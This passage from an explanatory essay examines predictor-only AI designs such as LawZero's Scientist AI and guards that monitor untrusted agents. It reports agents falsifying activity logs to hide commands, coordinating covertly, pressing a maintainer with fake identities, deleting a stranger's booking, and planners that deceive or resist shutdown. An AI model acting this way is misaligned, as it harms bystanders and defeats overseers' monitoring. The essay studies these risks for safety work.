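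People can also move abroad, where a law may be impossible to enforce against them even if it still applies. The three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The EU's rules reach foreign providers if people use a system's output in the EU, although use that the provider couldn't foresee or didn't authorise isn't enough by itself. Enforcing these laws abroad could be as hard as it would have been for Meta to enforce its licence against the Chinese army's researchers. Aguirre proposes an agreement that starts with the United States and China, an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and export controls on advanced chips for countries that stay out. This might work for large computing clusters, which are hard to hide, but customs officers can't stop a scaffold, which is a small text file.

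Legislators would also have to define a planner, which is as hard in a law as in a licence. The European Commission finds broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect it, but that description also fits the gardener's sprinkler program. Legislators can avoid the problem by regulating particular uses, as the EU does with recruitment, although such rules don't cover planners used for anything else. Ordinary criminal law already forbids attacking a hospital, with or without a planner, but it usually takes effect after the damage, and only if the police can find the person responsible.

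## Whether a predictor-only strategy needs to stop others at all

A predictor-only developer can accept that other people will build agents and still claim that its work makes those agents less dangerous. The claim is much stronger for some dangers than for others. In a *loss of control*, an AI system pursues a goal that nobody chose, which may be a harmful step towards an innocent goal. In *misuse*, a person chooses a harmful goal and the system pursues it as asked. If a booking program deletes strangers' gym reservations, that is a small loss of control when its owner only asked for a place in a class, and misuse when its owner wanted to ruin the gym.

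Someone can release an AI deliberately without choosing everything it does afterwards. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that some people might release a self-preserving AI on purpose, either for profit or because they would like machines to replace humanity.

### Guarding other people's agents

The developer could offer its predictor as a safeguard against agents it didn't build. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, Bengio proposed using such predictors to monitor untrusted agents and reject their dangerous outputs.

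In the 2025 design, the guard starts from a safety rule in ordinary language, such as "do not endanger patients". It generates several plausible readings of the rule and estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action breaks at least one of them. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the most natural reading and a 30 per cent chance of breaking a stricter one. The chance that it breaks at least one reading is then at least 30 per cent, so a guard with a 10 per cent threshold blocks it. A guard that checked only the most natural reading would have allowed it.

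Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The software around the agent can then install the patch, request a different plan or refer the decision to a person.

Bengio and colleagues require the guard to be at least as capable as the agent, because a more capable agent could easily get around it. This makes the guard expensive, since its predictor has to keep up with the best agents on the market. LawZero plans to fine-tune an existing leading model first and train a predictor from scratch later. The early guard would therefore depend on a model that learned by imitating people, which the full design avoids. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*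 quotes Bengio as saying that LawZero wants to demonstrate the method first, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million, according to TRT World. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since provided C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero's July 2026 press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, announced the formal safety case. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the step that rewrites the training text but don't supply a finished algorithm, and they leave much of the empirical testing to future work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026,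 says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guard for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Agents can also work against a guard. Lu and Bengio describe the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guard that relied on such records would give an honest assessment of a command the agent hadn't run. Lu and Bengio suggest a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't alter the monitor or learn anything from it.

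The 2026 safety guarantee doesn't cover this contest between an agent and its guard. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm across many users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and it concerns a guard that is itself dangerous. An honest guard can still make ordinary mistakes. If it missed 1 per cent of harmful replies, and the chatbot tried 100 different ones, the chance that at least one got through would be 63 per cent.

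Even a perfect guard does nothing for an agent whose owner declines to install it, and the owners who most need one may decline. Suppose careful owners run 900 agents, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm in a year, while reckless owners run 100, each with a 5 per cent chance. The expected number of serious harms in a year is 0.9 + 5, or 5.9. If a guard prevents nine harms in ten but only the careful owners install it, the number falls by 14 per cent, to 5.09. If they installed a perfect guard instead, it would fall by 15 per cent. If half the reckless owners joined the careful ones in installing the imperfect guard, it would fall by 52 per cent.

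This objection is nearly decisive for misuse, because a criminal has no reason to install a guard. It is weaker for loss of control, because a careless owner may well keep a guard that comes with the scaffold, and the owners of the most capable agents are often large organisations with reputations to protect. Most of the incidents that Lu and Bengio describe happened during cybersecurity tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

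But careful organisations sometimes turn safeguards off too. In one set of tests, UK AISI disabled the provider's cybersecurity filters to measure what the agents could do. One agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A guard could have stopped this only if AISI had left it on when disabling the other filters.

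An agent's owner also can't decline a guard that somebody else runs. A bank could have the predictor assess every request it receives, whichever agent sent it. The bank's guard would have less information than one inside the agent's scaffold, because it would receive the request but not the rest of the plan. Legislators could require both kinds of guard, though this rule, like others, would be hard to enforce against people who hide.

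### Agents built on an honest predictor

If outsiders are going to build agents anyway, they might do less harm with an honest predictor than with a model trained to act. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the misbehaviour of current agents to their training. They first learn to imitate text by people who had goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for correct answers, completed tasks and human approval. Afterwards, they behave as if still earning those rewards, and nobody has written down exactly what goals those rewards imply. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them without being asked.

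When an agent searches with an honest predictor, its goal is a line in the scaffold, such as "maximise the probability that the tomatoes are healthy in August". An auditor can read that line, and the owner can change it without retraining anything. The scaffold can also log the predicted results of each option, so after an accident an investigator can see why the agent chose the option it did. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, together with its guardrails, would be a good starting point for agents with stronger guarantees, but they haven't yet shown that such an agent is safe.

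How much of the advantage remains depends on how the outsider adds the planner. Search keeps the goal in readable code. The imitation loop brings back some human aims, because an accurate prediction of what an expert would do reflects the expert's ambition and fear of losing a job. Reinforcement learning on the predictor's weights restores the rewards the design left out, so an agent made that way loses most of the advantage. An outsider may still choose this method because it performs better.

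Where the advantage survives, it matters more as the number of agents grows. If a model contains a hidden goal, every agent built on it has the same one, and the agents may end up working together without their owners' knowledge. In the tests before the Hugging Face attack, according to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were meant to work separately. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. A thousand agents that search with an honest predictor would have the goals their owners gave them, and most of those goals would have nothing to do with one another. That makes harms that need many agents at once less likely. (The agents would still share any honest mistakes the predictor made.)

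### How honest predictions can lead to a harmful plan

A goal written in readable code can still be bad, or it can be innocent but pursued by harmful means. Lu and Bengio describe a case, reported by ABC News, of an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude whether it could move him up. The booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the top of the list. The man, now third, immediately asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the other person's place.

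A planner that used an honest predictor of the kind LawZero wants to build could do much the same as Claude, which isn't such a predictor. Suppose the scaffold's goal is to get its owner into the class, and the predictor returns the following accurate probabilities.

| Action | Owner gets into the class | Someone ahead loses a place without agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 10% | 0% |
| Ask the gym to enlarge the class | 25% | 0% |
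| Cancel the three people ahead | 70% | 100% |
| Tell those three that the class is off, so that they withdraw | 55% | 2% |

A planner that uses only the first column cancels the three reservations. Its owner then adds a rule that subtracts the second column from the first. The planner now sends the false message, which scores 0.53, compared with 0.25 for asking the gym, 0.10 for waiting and −0.30 for cancelling.

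The predictor correctly estimated that the three people would probably agree to give up their places, and it gave no one false information. The rule didn't cover why they would agree. If the owner also forbade false messages, the planner would pick something else the rules had failed to mention. The guard from the 2025 design might well have caught this if the owner had installed it, because on one plausible reading a person who agrees because of a lie hasn't really agreed.

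Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2025 paper, writing that harmful subgoals could return if somebody asks the system for plans, even though no reward is involved. Picking the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. When a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may also find a loophole in them. For a bigger goal than a gym class, the plan most likely to succeed may include keeping people from switching the agent off, because a stopped agent rarely finishes its task. The paper's remedies include guardrails and questions about a hypothetical world in which the system's answer has no effect. An outsider writes both the scaffold and the questions, so the outsider decides whether to use either remedy.

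A predictor-only design reduces the risk of losing control even after other people add a planner to the predictor, if they use search and don't change the predictor's weights. It removes, or at least makes much rarer, the hidden goals that the model might acquire in training. It doesn't reduce misuse at all, and a planner can still find harmful steps toward a badly worded goal, although readable code makes those steps easier to trace and correct.

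Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing serious harm through a hidden goal, the same chance through a badly worded goal, and the same chance through misuse. The expected number of harms is three a year. Removing the hidden goals reduces it to two, but the chance of at least one serious harm in a year falls only from 95 to 86 per cent.

An honest predictor without a guardrail could even make misuse easier, because it would help a poisoner, while a model trained to have decent values might refuse. This is a serious argument for teaching AI systems good goals instead of leaving goals out. The argument is weaker if the weights are open, since outsiders can remove the refusals, or if a provider serves the predictor behind a guardrail. It looks strongest against a published predictor that nobody else's model can match, since even a weakened refusal might have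 stopped some beginners.

### Research and defence before rival agents mature

A developer could also use its predictor to prepare for other people's agents. The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar case in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part, instead of as a single agent with its own long-term goals. People could then use very capable services for security and monitoring before any dangerous agent appeared. He thought a world prepared in this way need not be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent that arrived later. Drexler's services include more than predictors, since they may plan and act within their tasks.

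Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent with firm assurances of safety, and if so, how. Researchers could ask an existing agent instead, but an agent with hidden goals might fool them, for instance by proposing code with a back door. A predictor that really had no goals would have no reason to do this.

A predictor could save researchers time by choosing their experiments. Suppose they have two equally likely theories about why a model deceives its testers. One experiment gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time if the first theory is true and 10 per cent of the time if the second is. For another experiment, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. The expected reduction in uncertainty, or information gain, is 0.53 bits for the first experiment and 0.03 bits for the second, where 1 bit would settle the question.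 The researchers would have to repeat the weaker experiment many times to learn as much. In the 2025 design, the system is more likely to propose experiments that should yield more information, a guardrail screens out dangerous proposals, and people carry out the rest.

The predictor could also help defenders find weaknesses in software before rival agents can exploit them, but it could help attackers in the same way. Bengio and colleagues themselves list designing biological weapons and propaganda to sway elections among the ways people could misuse it.

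Even a guard that only allows or blocks actions may help a saboteur. If it blocks a plan because the plan would probably cut off a city's power, the saboteur learns that the plan would probably work and can carry it out with an agent that has no guard. The provider might notice an account whose plans it keeps blocking, but a saboteur who already has a few good ideas wouldn't need many attempts.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends largely on who gets the predictor first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the predictor can find 90 of them. If the defenders get it first and repair all 90, an attacker with the same predictor finds nothing, because it misses the same ten flaws. If they have repaired only 60 when the attacker gets access, the attacker can find the other 30 and may need just one. A developer that publishes the predictor's weights without warning gives both sides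 access on the same day, so the defenders get no head start.

A head start helps defenders less in biology than in software, because they must develop, test and manufacture a vaccine before they can immunize people against a new pathogen. The case for defence is therefore much weaker in biology, where an attacker could gain more from the same predictor than defenders do.

Bengio and colleagues don't expect prediction to be enough for every defence. They write that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to protect humanity from a rogue one, which hostile actors could create by turning a non-agentic AI into an agent. They think regulations and treaties can reduce this danger but not eliminate it. If they are right, a developer that left out the planner for safety might one day have to help build one to defend against someone else's.
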